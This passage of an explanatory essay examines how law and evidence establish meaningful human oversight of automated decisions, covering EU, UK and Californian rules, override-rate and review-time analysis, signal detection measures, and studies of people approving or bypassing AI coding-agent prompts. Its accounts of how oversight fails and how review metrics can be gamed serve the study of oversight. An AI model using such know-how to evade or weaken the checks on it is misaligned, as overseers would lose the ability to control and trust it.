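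The guidance is not law. According to the *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the authority describes the draft as a tool and explicitly not as a checklist, and several respondents asked about its legal status. A company that answers every question well can still lose in court, although it would be unwise to ignore questions its regulator is likely to ask.

In advice on Article 22 of the GDPR, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) accepted that public bodies may use software to select cases for inspection without specific legislation, so that officials can then assess those cases with meaningful human intervention. The agencies must first examine and address the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically. If officials simply adopt the software's selection as their conclusion, the review is weak and the agency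 also has a problem with its legal basis.

### The AI Act: enabled and competent

Courts apply Article 22 to decisions that have already been made, while the AI Act regulates the system and the workplace in advance. The Act divides responsibilities between "providers", who develop a system, and "deployers", who use it.

Article 14(4) requires a provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override an output and stop the system safely. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

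In the benefits office, the software company would supply a manual, an explanation of each recommendation and a working override. The agency would supply a trained official with enough authority to use them. An inspector could verify all of this before the official reviews any claims. Neither organisation breaks these rules merely because the official later misses an error.

Article 14(1) requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee. Sterz and colleagues read this as a minimum threshold, under which the oversight measures must be capable of reducing risk. Even on this reading, the requirement concerns what oversight can do, but a claimant's lawyer could still use results as evidence. If trained officials with a working override function missed all 500 wrong recommendations, it would be hard to argue that anyone could effectively oversee that system. Deployers must keep the automatic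 logs that they control for at least six months, so some of this evidence should exist.

Nobody has to comply with these rules yet. Under a 2026 amendment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including many decisions about benefits and jobs, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Technical standards are supposed to make the duties more specific in the meantime. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The Commission cited delays to such standards as a reason for proposing the postponement. The international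 bodies ISO and IEC have been working separately on ISO/IEC 42105, which offers guidance on human oversight but doesn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with EU law.

Sterz and colleagues point out that even after a standard is finished, a court hearing a dispute will have to examine whether the particular oversight measures meet the effectiveness requirement in Article 14(1). They add that Article 14(4) is too vague to guide the people writing the standard, who may therefore produce one that a court later finds inadequate.

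### Why automation bias is hard to prove

The AI Act is unusual among statutes in naming a psychological bias, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences, including the difficulty of enforcing a duty to make people aware of a bias. They argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen but can't control a deployer who gives each official 200 claims a day. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should target awareness or regulate the risk of bias directly.

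An organisation can document an overseer's awareness of automation bias with a training certificate, but the certificate is weak evidence of how well the overseer performs. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the EU AI Act singles out this bias, since hindsight bias, overconfidence and exhaustion can also undermine an overseer.

Proving that the bias affected a particular decision is much harder. Researchers detect it by comparing groups, such as people who see a wrong recommendation and people who judge the same cases without one. A claimant has only one decision and would have to show what the official would have decided if the software had recommended something else.

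Suppose a study found that officials working alone wrongly refuse 8 of 100 eligible claimants, and that officials who see a wrong recommendation to refuse wrongly refuse 20 of 100 similar claimants. If 8 of those 20 would have been refused anyway, the recommendation caused the other 12, so the chance that it caused any particular refusal is 60 percent. That might be enough for a court that requires causation to be more likely than not, but it would not be enough for one that requires near certainty. To prove bias, the claimant would also need the system's error rate, because following a very accurate system is sometimes reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong.

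Claimants will rarely have any of this evidence. It will usually be easier to show that the official had no time, no access to the file or no authority to disagree, because these limits on the official's ability to review leave traces in documents.

### Britain puts the phrase into statute

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

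The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it allows the Secretary of State to make regulations specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could greatly change what an organisation has to prove. If one made sign-off by a trained official enough, a court would need to check only the signature and the training record.

The Act also now lets organisations take most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they inform people, let them comment, and give them a way to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Organisations therefore have less reason than under the EU's rules to pretend that a person reviewed a decision, although the person who handles a complaint can also approve the software's decision without examining it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

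The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, described real review in AI guidance that predates the new law. It expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The careful benefits reviewer who records only a name and a date would struggle to prove they had made that assessment. This gives the agency a good reason to keep better records, though it may seem unfair to the reviewer.

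In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

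A reviewer could be competent, diligent and free to disagree, and still not meet the committee's demand for independence, because people who see a risk score before they read a file tend to interpret the file in light of the score. If reviewers recorded their judgements before seeing the output, that would be good evidence of independence, but no British law requires this, and the committee's report only makes recommendations to the government.

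### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, have until January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement.

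The regulations define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. A person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The knowledge and authority requirements concern whether the person is able to review the decision, while the analysis requirement concerns whether they actually do so. A manager who just reads an applicant's score and clicks "reject" fails the test, even if company policy lets managers decide however they want.

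As with the GDPR, a business that passes the test avoids the obligations for automated decisions, which include telling people about the technology beforehand and, in many cases, letting them opt out. The result doesn't depend on the quality of the analysis, so a manager who studies every application closely still counts as involved even if they consistently make worse choices than the software.

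California legislators also tried to regulate dismissals with SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The bill would have forbidden employers to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing workers. If an employer relied primarily on the system's output, a human reviewer would have had to compile and review other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced SB 947 on the same subject in 2026.

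A duty to compile information is easier to enforce than a duty to think, because compiling information produces records. If a warehouse worker challenges a dismissal, for example, a court can check whether the employer has interview notes. A reviewer can still gather a file and ignore it, but that takes more effort than clicking to approve, and the court can compare the file with the decision.

### A law that asks about effects

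The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through apps, such as delivery and ride-hailing services. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Much of Article 10 concerns whether overseers are able to do their job. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override decisions. The Directive also protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for overriding decisions, which would have helped the Polish advisers. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account.

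Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how individual decisions that automated systems take or support affect the people who work for them. The evaluation covers working conditions and equal treatment where relevant. If it reveals a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing or abandoning the system.

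Of the five regimes, this one comes closest to requiring results. Under this rule, a delivery company could not simply report that two trained people supervise its software. It would have to examine what happened to couriers, and if those with foreign names lost their accounts twice as often as others, it could not answer that finding with the supervisors' certificates.

The duty still doesn't require platforms to check whether the overseer is effective, because it concerns the effects of the decisions. Good effects might come from accurate software, and bad effects might have been much worse without the overseer. A platform could identify the overseer's contribution by comparing the software's original outputs with the final decisions, but Article 10 does not expressly require this. The platform also carries out the evaluation itself, though involving workers' representatives and giving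 them the findings offers some protection against a flattering report.

### Do four conditions prove success?

Much of this law relies on proof of ability, so the definition of ability matters. Sterz and colleagues define their four conditions for an effective overseer precisely, and treat each as necessary and all four together as sufficient.

Causal power means that the overseer can sufficiently affect the relevant part of the world. The benefits official has it if entering a different decision changes what the claimant receives. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control means being able to decide on any available course of action and carry it out, which an exhausted official may be unable to do. Fitting intentions are those suited to the role, in this case to reduce risks while giving due weight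 to other interests. An official who overrides the system to disadvantage a minority lacks fitting intentions despite having the other three qualities.

On this account, a person is morally responsible for what happens if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The paper summarizes its position as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". It treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and does not specify how much is enough in a given setting.

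Sterz and colleagues use the conditions to find gaps in Article 14(4). The abilities to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, while understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. But the list doesn't mention the system's input. An official who interprets a recommendation perfectly but never sees the income figure behind it won't notice a misplaced decimal point in that figure. The Act also barely covers intentions, which is understandable because they are difficult to inspect. Organisations can at least look for incentives that distort them. For example, officials may leave some errors alone if they must file a report after every override, though having to answer for their decisions may make them more attentive.

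Whether the conditions prove success depends on what "sufficient knowledge" means. Suppose 200 of the agency's 500 wrong recommendations come from employers reporting false wages, and the payslips on file repeat the false figures. An official with full authority, good training, plenty of time and good intentions will still approve all 200.

If sufficient knowledge means training and access to the file, this official meets all four conditions and still prevents none of those errors. An inspector can then check the conditions in advance, but meeting them only makes success possible for some claims and doesn't show that it happened. If sufficient knowledge means knowing enough to prevent the harm, the official lacked epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues lean towards this stricter meaning, since they expect an overseer to know enough to achieve the relevant objectives. Under this meaning, the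 conditions come much closer to guaranteeing success, but a training certificate no longer proves that anyone meets them. The inspector would have to find out whether the official can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, which the conditions were supposed to establish.

Officials' working conditions are more useful for proving that review is inadequate than for proving that it works. If officials can't change a recommendation, or have thirty seconds to read a forty-page file, an inspector can report that the review is inadequate without reopening any claims. If their powers, files, workload and incentives are all adequate, the inspector still has to look at how they handled the claims.

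## What do override rates and review times show?

The easiest way to examine how officials handled their claims is to read the decision log, the software's record of each case. A good log contains the system's output, the final decision, the time the reviewer spent, the files they opened and any reasons they gave.

| Log entry | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System's output | What the software recommended before anyone reviewed it | Whether the recommendation was right |
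| Final decision | Whether the reviewer changed the output | Whether a change was an improvement, and whether the reviewer examined what they left alone |
| Time spent | That nobody could have reviewed the case, if the time is short enough | What the reviewer did during a longer time |
| Files opened | That the reviewer never saw a document | Whether they read or understood the documents they opened |
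| Reasons given | What the reviewer was prepared to put on record | Whether the reason led to the decision or came afterwards |

The software has to store its recommendation separately from the final decision, because nobody can count overrides later if an official's correction replaces the recommendation. The agency should also keep the file as it stood when the official made the decision, since a payslip that arrived a week later could make a sensible decision look careless. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, points out that an approval record may not show what information the reviewer had or whether they made their own assessment.

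Written reasons are often too short to be much use as evidence that an overseer thought about a decision. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for signs of declining effort in the comments that programmers leave when they review code from AI agents. The median comment had 11 words, and reviewers differed so much in what they commented on that no fixed set of measures suited all of them. A short reason can still be good evidence if it contains a fact that appears only in the file, such as "March payslip counted twice", which an inspector can check in a minute.

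An approval does not show that the reviewer understood what they approved. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use AI coding agents. Those who found monitoring more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand.

### 400 overrides and no improvement

An override rate close to the system's error rate doesn't show that the reviewer is reducing errors. Suppose the system is wrong in 500 of the 10,000 cases (5 percent) and the benefits reviewer overrides 400 recommendations (4 percent). If 200 of the overridden recommendations were wrong and 200 were right, the reviewer has missed 300 errors and introduced 200 new ones. That leaves 500 wrong final decisions, as many as if the agency had followed the software every time.

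Other people could produce the same 4 percent with very different results:

| Who overrides 400 recommendations | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones spoiled | Errors missed | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer whose overrides are all correct | 400 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The reviewer above | 200 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Someone who picks 400 claims at random | about 20 | about 380 | about 480 | about 860 |

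If each decision is a choice between paying and refusing, every correct override removes one error and every incorrect override adds one. Overrides reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of them are correct, whatever the system's error rate. The log doesn't show which overrides are correct, so investigators have to establish the right answer for at least a sample of them. They also need to know the right answers to measure the detection rate and the false override rate.

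A higher override rate is no more reassuring. The earlier reviewer who left the agency with 600 errors had a rate of 7 percent.

The total number of errors can also stay the same while who bears them changes. If all 400 overrides turned refusals into payments, wrongful refusals would fall from 300 to 100 and wrongful payments would rise from 200 to 400. The agency would meet its target of at most 120 wrongful refusals but exceed its limit of 200 wrongful payments. The log records the direction of each override, so the agency can at least count the overrides in each direction.

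### What a very low override rate can mean

If the log contains 10 overrides in 10,000 claims, the override rate is 0.1 percent whether the system made only 10 errors and the reviewer caught them all, or it made 500 and the reviewer approved nearly everything without checking.

An independent estimate of the system's error rate would distinguish between these possibilities. If the system made 500 errors, 10 overrides can't have corrected more than 2 percent of them. The agency can apply the same reasoning to its target. To reduce wrongful refusals from 300 to 120, a reviewer has to turn at least 180 refusals into payments. If the log contains only 100 such changes, the reviewer has missed the target even if every change was right. If it contains 250, the reviewer may or may not have met it.

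Override rates also go out of date. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, about an audit it began in 2021, gives a 95 percent agreement rate for VioGén, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same percentage to a 2014 study. If both rely on that study, the figure is more than a decade old, and Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) reports that the government has since made significant changes to the system. The figure may therefore be a poor guide to what officers do today.

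The average also hides which scores the officers accepted. Officers can raise a score by hand, according to AlgorithmWatch, so they can correct the software when it underestimates the danger. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid in 2022 that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. An officer entered answers to 35 yes-or-no questions, VioGén rated her as low risk, and the police accepted the rating. An override log would record this as an agreement, just as it would for women with the same rating who came to no harm.

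Staff in Poland's employment service could have influenced a job seeker's category without overriding it. They conducted a computer-based interview in which each entry earned between 0 and 8 points towards the category, according to GISWatch, a report series on digital rights. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 preset answers, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. An adviser who thought somebody deserved more help could have chosen a different answer and perhaps obtained a different category, and this would not have counted as an override.

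Polish advisers could also disagree with the system without any record of it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44 percent of local job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent thought the system should change. Where managers had forbidden overrides, a log would have shown advisers agreeing with the system even if they thought it was useless.

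### When only disagreement needs a reason

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend which immigration cases staff should act on next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* uses them to show that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that this design pushes them towards accepting.

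In a dispute over what it had to publish about the tool, the Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). An accepted recommendation has no effect until somebody enters it in a separate casework system. The department also checks the tool's rules every year on a random sample of data. The ICO accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but it was ruling on disclosure and did not assess how well officials review recommendations.

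Neither side has given an override rate, and the rule requiring a written reason for each override would make one hard to interpret. An official at the benefits agency with 200 claims to decide in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the agency adopted the same rule and a written reason took five minutes, every override would use up the time for two other claims. A low override rate might then mean only that officials didn't have time to disagree.

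The rule also leaves acceptances unexplained in the log, and those are the entries an inspector would check for rubber-stamping. If the log keeps only the final entry for each decision, a rejection that an official later withdraws will look like agreement from the start. The agency could avoid most of these problems by keeping every entry and asking officials for a short reason on a random sample of decisions, whether they agreed or not.

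### When review times are strong evidence

Review times are most useful when they are too short for a person to have reviewed the case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged tests and procedures that did not match the patient's diagnosis. The doctors signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

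With an average this low, at most one case in 50 can have had a full minute of review. For one medical director, the number of denials alone rules out a minute's review of each. Internal records list 121,000 denials under her name in January and February 2022. At a minute each, these would have taken more than 2,000 hours, but the two months contain only 1,416.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. If the records are accurate, the doctors cannot have read most of the files. That doesn't establish how many denials were wrong, because the matching rule may often have been right. An outside doctor who reviewed one denial, for a $350 blood test, thought it was wrong. The test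 had confirmed that the patient lacked vitamin D.

A short review time is strong evidence of a cursory review only if the recorded time covers all the work. If a benefits official reads 20 files in the morning and enters 20 approvals after lunch, the system will record only a few seconds for each. An inspector should therefore check when the official opened the files and whether the official could read them outside the system. The agency also needs a realistic minimum review time, which it can find by timing careful officials on claims of different lengths.

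Long review times are weak evidence of careful review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code from AI agents by 400 people who had each done at least ten. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, but the reviewers don't seem to have become more careful. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the number of comments per review fell by 22 percent. Review time was measured from when the agent submitted the code, so the code may simply have waited longer for someone to open it.

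Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably became less attentive through habit. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the researchers had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, the reviewers may have been right to approve more of it.

A log of active time, when the reviewer is scrolling or typing, is better than a log of elapsed time, but it still doesn't show whether the reviewer is reading or just scrolling.

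### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, which generates a lot of approval data. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool approve 97 percent of these prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the tool presents. Most of the commands are probably safe and routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, while a plan gives people more to disagree with. An evaluator who combined the two into one override rate would miss this difference.

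The 97 percent also excludes commands that users have told the tool to stop asking about. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which act directly on the computer. It also found that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic published these figures while replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

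Approval rates and interruption rates can support opposite conclusions about how carefully people oversee a tool. The Decoder reports other Anthropic data in which new users let the tool run without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. That difference could suggest carelessness, but experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with about 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in method, in which experienced users let the tool work until something goes wrong.

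Users objected far more often in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. They interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back in another 45.7 percent, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. These early adopters were working on public projects and may be unusually attentive. The figures also rely on a language model's classifications.

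In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65 percent of the code it produced ended up in the user's project, compared with 56 percent when human and agent wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean the output was better or that users scrutinised it less. A benefits agency whose reviewers approved a rising share of automated decisions would face the same uncertainty.

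### How to meet a target without reviewing anything

An indicator becomes weaker evidence once managers reward people for it. A reviewer who has to override 4 percent of 10,000 recommendations can meet the target by picking 400 claims at random, which raises the number of errors from 500 to about 860. Changing 400 payments by a penny each would also meet the target, with less harm. A ceiling on overrides is no better, because a reviewer who has reached it has to approve errors they have noticed.

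Minimum review times are even easier to satisfy. If the software won't accept a decision for five minutes, the reviewer can open the file and do something else until the time is up, and can scroll to the last page without reading if the software requires that too.

Maximum times do more damage because they also constrain people who want to do the job properly. According to ProPublica, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for requests to authorise expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors reportedly complained that they could not do good work at that speed. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Managers who use logged review times to push for speed can cause the rubber-stamping that an inspector later finds in the log.

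### Combinations that are harder to fake

Reviewers can easily produce a given number of overrides, but it is harder to concentrate them where the errors are. Suppose that 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 claims come from self-employed people, and that the software gets 200 of these and 300 of the others wrong. A reviewer who overrides 4 percent of all claims at random will override about 40 from self-employed people. A reviewer who finds errors should override many more of those claims, because errors are six times as common among them.

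A reviewer who knows this pattern could imitate it, but faults that nobody has discovered yet are harder to anticipate. If an update causes 300 wrong refusals in March and the agency discovers the fault in May, it can check the March log to see which reviewers' overrides rose.

The agency can also assign claims to reviewers at random. If each of ten reviewers gets 1,000 claims, each should see about 50 wrong recommendations. If nine reviewers override between 30 and 50 recommendations and the tenth overrides two, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the agency can investigate it. The tenth reviewer is not necessarily at fault, since the others may be overriding correct recommendations.

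Review times are more informative when compared with the length of the file. A reviewer who spends five minutes on both a two-page claim and a sixty-page claim is probably working to a set time per claim.

Yu and colleagues recommend "streak audits", in which someone rechecks long runs of approvals. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and the errors occur at random, a perfect reviewer would still produce about three runs of 100 or more approvals in 10,000 claims. The chance of a run of 200 or more is less than one in 50, so a run that long is a good reason to reopen the claims in it.

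All of these comparisons work better if investigators also reopen some decisions at random. A small sample would then expose a reviewer who overrides at random, because 19 out of 20 of those overrides would reject a correct recommendation. Unread approvals are much harder to expose. If a reviewer approved every recommendation without looking and investigators reopened 50 of those claims, they would expect to find only two or three errors.

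## How well does the overseer tell wrong outputs from right ones?

Once investigators know which recommendations were wrong, they can calculate two rates for each reviewer. The detection rate, *H*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate, *F*, is the share of correct ones. The benefits reviewer who corrected 200 of 500 wrong recommendations and wrongly overrode 200 of 9,500 correct ones has an *H* of 40 percent and an *F* of about 2.1 percent.

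Neither figure means much alone, because a reviewer can get a perfect *H* by overriding everything or a perfect *F* by overriding nothing. This reviewer does well on both and is 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one, but the agency still makes 500 errors, as many as it would make without any review.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone has sounded. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers who look for errors. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well the overseer can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily the overseer reports an error given the evidence.

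We can model the reviewer as feeling some degree of suspicion about each file. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct ones arouse more than some wrong ones. The reviewer overrides a recommendation when their suspicion passes a threshold. If they lower the threshold, they will catch more errors but also override more correct recommendations, without getting any better at telling the two apart.

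The simplest version of the theory assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for correct recommendations and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, or *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 because half the curve lies below its centre. For the benefits reviewer, *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.021) is −2.03, so *d′* is about 1.8. Someone who overrode claims at random would have a *d′* of 0.

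A *d′* of 1.8 is fairly good. If the agency gave this reviewer pairs of files, one with a wrong recommendation and one with a correct one, the theory predicts they would pick out the wrong one about 90 percent of the time. But the real job has 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so even a low false override rate produces many unnecessary overrides.

The bell curves are a simplification. Reviewers may easily spot a misplaced decimal point but be unable to detect a false payslip, and a single *d′* averages over both kinds of error. If reviewers rate their suspicion of each recommendation from 1 to 6, evaluators can work out what *H* and *F* would have been at several thresholds.

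A manager who tells reviewers to be more critical will probably lower their threshold for calling an output wrong, but they may need more time or better information to become more sensitive, meaning better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they knew of the system's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades.

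### The break-even condition

Let *p* be the system error rate. As a share of all outputs, the reviewer corrects *H*·*p* and spoils *F*·(1 − *p*). If every error does the same harm, review helps only when

*H*·*p* > *F*·(1 − *p*), or equivalently *H*/*F* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

At an error rate of 5 percent, *H*/*F* has to be above 0.95/0.05 = 19. The benefits reviewer's ratio is exactly 19, so the gains and losses cancel out. This rule is equivalent to requiring more than half of overrides to be correct, but it also shows how the required ratio depends on the software's error rate. The table applies the reviewer's *H* and *F* to 10,000 claims at three system error rates.

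| System error rate | *H*/*F* must exceed | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 400 | about 189 | about 211 fewer |
| 5 percent | 19 | 200 | 200 | none |
| 1 percent | 99 | 40 | about 208 | about 168 more |

If a software update reduced the system's error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, the same reviewer would become harmful, and the agency would make about 268 errors with the reviewer instead of 100 without. An agency therefore can't keep relying on reviewer tests it ran before an update.

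Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive a limit on override rates that an agency can check using its log and an estimate of the system's error rate. When there are only two possible decisions, a reviewer whose override rate is more than twice the system's error rate makes the results less accurate, because most of their overrides must be wrong even if they catch every error. After the update, the benefits reviewer would override about 2.5 percent of recommendations, which is above the limit of 2 percent. Staying below the limit doesn't show that a reviewer improves accuracy. At the old error rate, the limit was 10 percent and the reviewer still achieved no improvement.

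The reviewer could do better by raising their threshold. With the same *d′* and a 5 percent system error rate, they would override about 163 recommendations at the best threshold, correcting 111 errors and introducing 52. At a 1 percent error rate, they would override only about 7 in 10,000 claims, for a net gain of 2 errors corrected. An auditor might suspect rubber-stamping because the detection rate would be below 5 percent, but more overrides at the same sensitivity would make the results worse. To improve much on very accurate software, this reviewer would need to become more sensitive, for instance by seeing wage records that the software doesn't use.

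In practice, *H* and *F* would probably change along with the software. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes a tendency for people to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident when they oversee a reliable system. Dunning and colleagues (2024), cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, found that people relied too much on highly capable automation and too little on less capable automation. Some of this is sensible, because a reviewer should need stronger evidence to override a system that is rarely wrong. But a reviewer who stops reading the files also loses sensitivity, and will be poorly prepared if a later update makes the software worse.

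*Systems with Human Monitors* models a person and an automated monitor watching for the same problem, using noisy information that partly overlaps. The threshold that works best for the machine alone is not the best for the pair. An agency whose software flags suspicious claims for review should therefore choose how many to flag by testing the software and the reviewers together.

### When some errors do more harm

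So far, every error has counted the same. If *C*<sub>miss</sub> is the harm from leaving a wrong output in place and *C*<sub>false</sub> is the harm from overriding a correct one, review reduces total harm when

*H*·*p*·*C*<sub>miss</sub> > *F*·(1 − *p*)·*C*<sub>false</sub>

After the update, the benefits reviewer corrects 40 errors and introduces about 208. The review is still worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than about 5.2 times as much harm as each new one. A missed tumour could easily be that much more harmful than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

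In a benefits office, the harm from an override depends on whether it changes a refusal to a payment or a payment to a refusal. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 recommendations are refusals, 300 of them wrong, and 8,000 are payments, 200 of them wrong. Suppose also that the agency considers a wrongful refusal three times as harmful as a wrongful payment.

| Recommendation | System error rate | *H*/*F* must exceed, equal harm | *H*/*F* must exceed, refusals three times as harmful |
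|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 15 percent | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Pay | 2.5 percent | 39 | 117 |

A reviewer should therefore overturn refusals fairly readily and overturn payments only on very strong evidence. The agency has to calculate *H* and *F* separately for refusals and payments to check whether reviewers do this. It also has to choose the factor of three itself, because data about reviewers can't determine it.

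### Appropriate reliance

*H* and *F* don't show why a reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation. The software may have misled them, or they may have made the same mistake without it. To separate these cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide first without advice and then again after seeing it. They calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
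- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

These rates leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the system's advice, which is a problem for anyone evaluating oversight because both can be wrong. Suppose the benefits reviewer, working alone, would have made the same mistake as the software on 250 of its 500 wrong recommendations. On the other 250, the reviewer was right at first and stayed right 200 times. Their RSR is 80 percent, but their detection rate is only 40 percent, because RSR excludes the first 250 cases, even though those claimants also get wrong decisions.

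In an online experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from software. When the software didn't explain its advice, participants who were initially wrong switched to correct advice about 30 percent of the time, and participants who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice about 72 percent of the time. When the software highlighted the words that had influenced its classification, the first figure rose to about 39 percent and the second hardly changed. The reviews were selected so that half of the advice was wrong, so people might behave differently at a 5 percent error rate.

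The two rates can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that listed influential features, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. The examples may have made people more willing to follow any advice, good or bad. In signal detection terms, their threshold for disagreeing would have risen without their sensitivity improving.

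*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow the system from how well they choose when to follow it. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the system when the two disagree. It compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each side is to be right.

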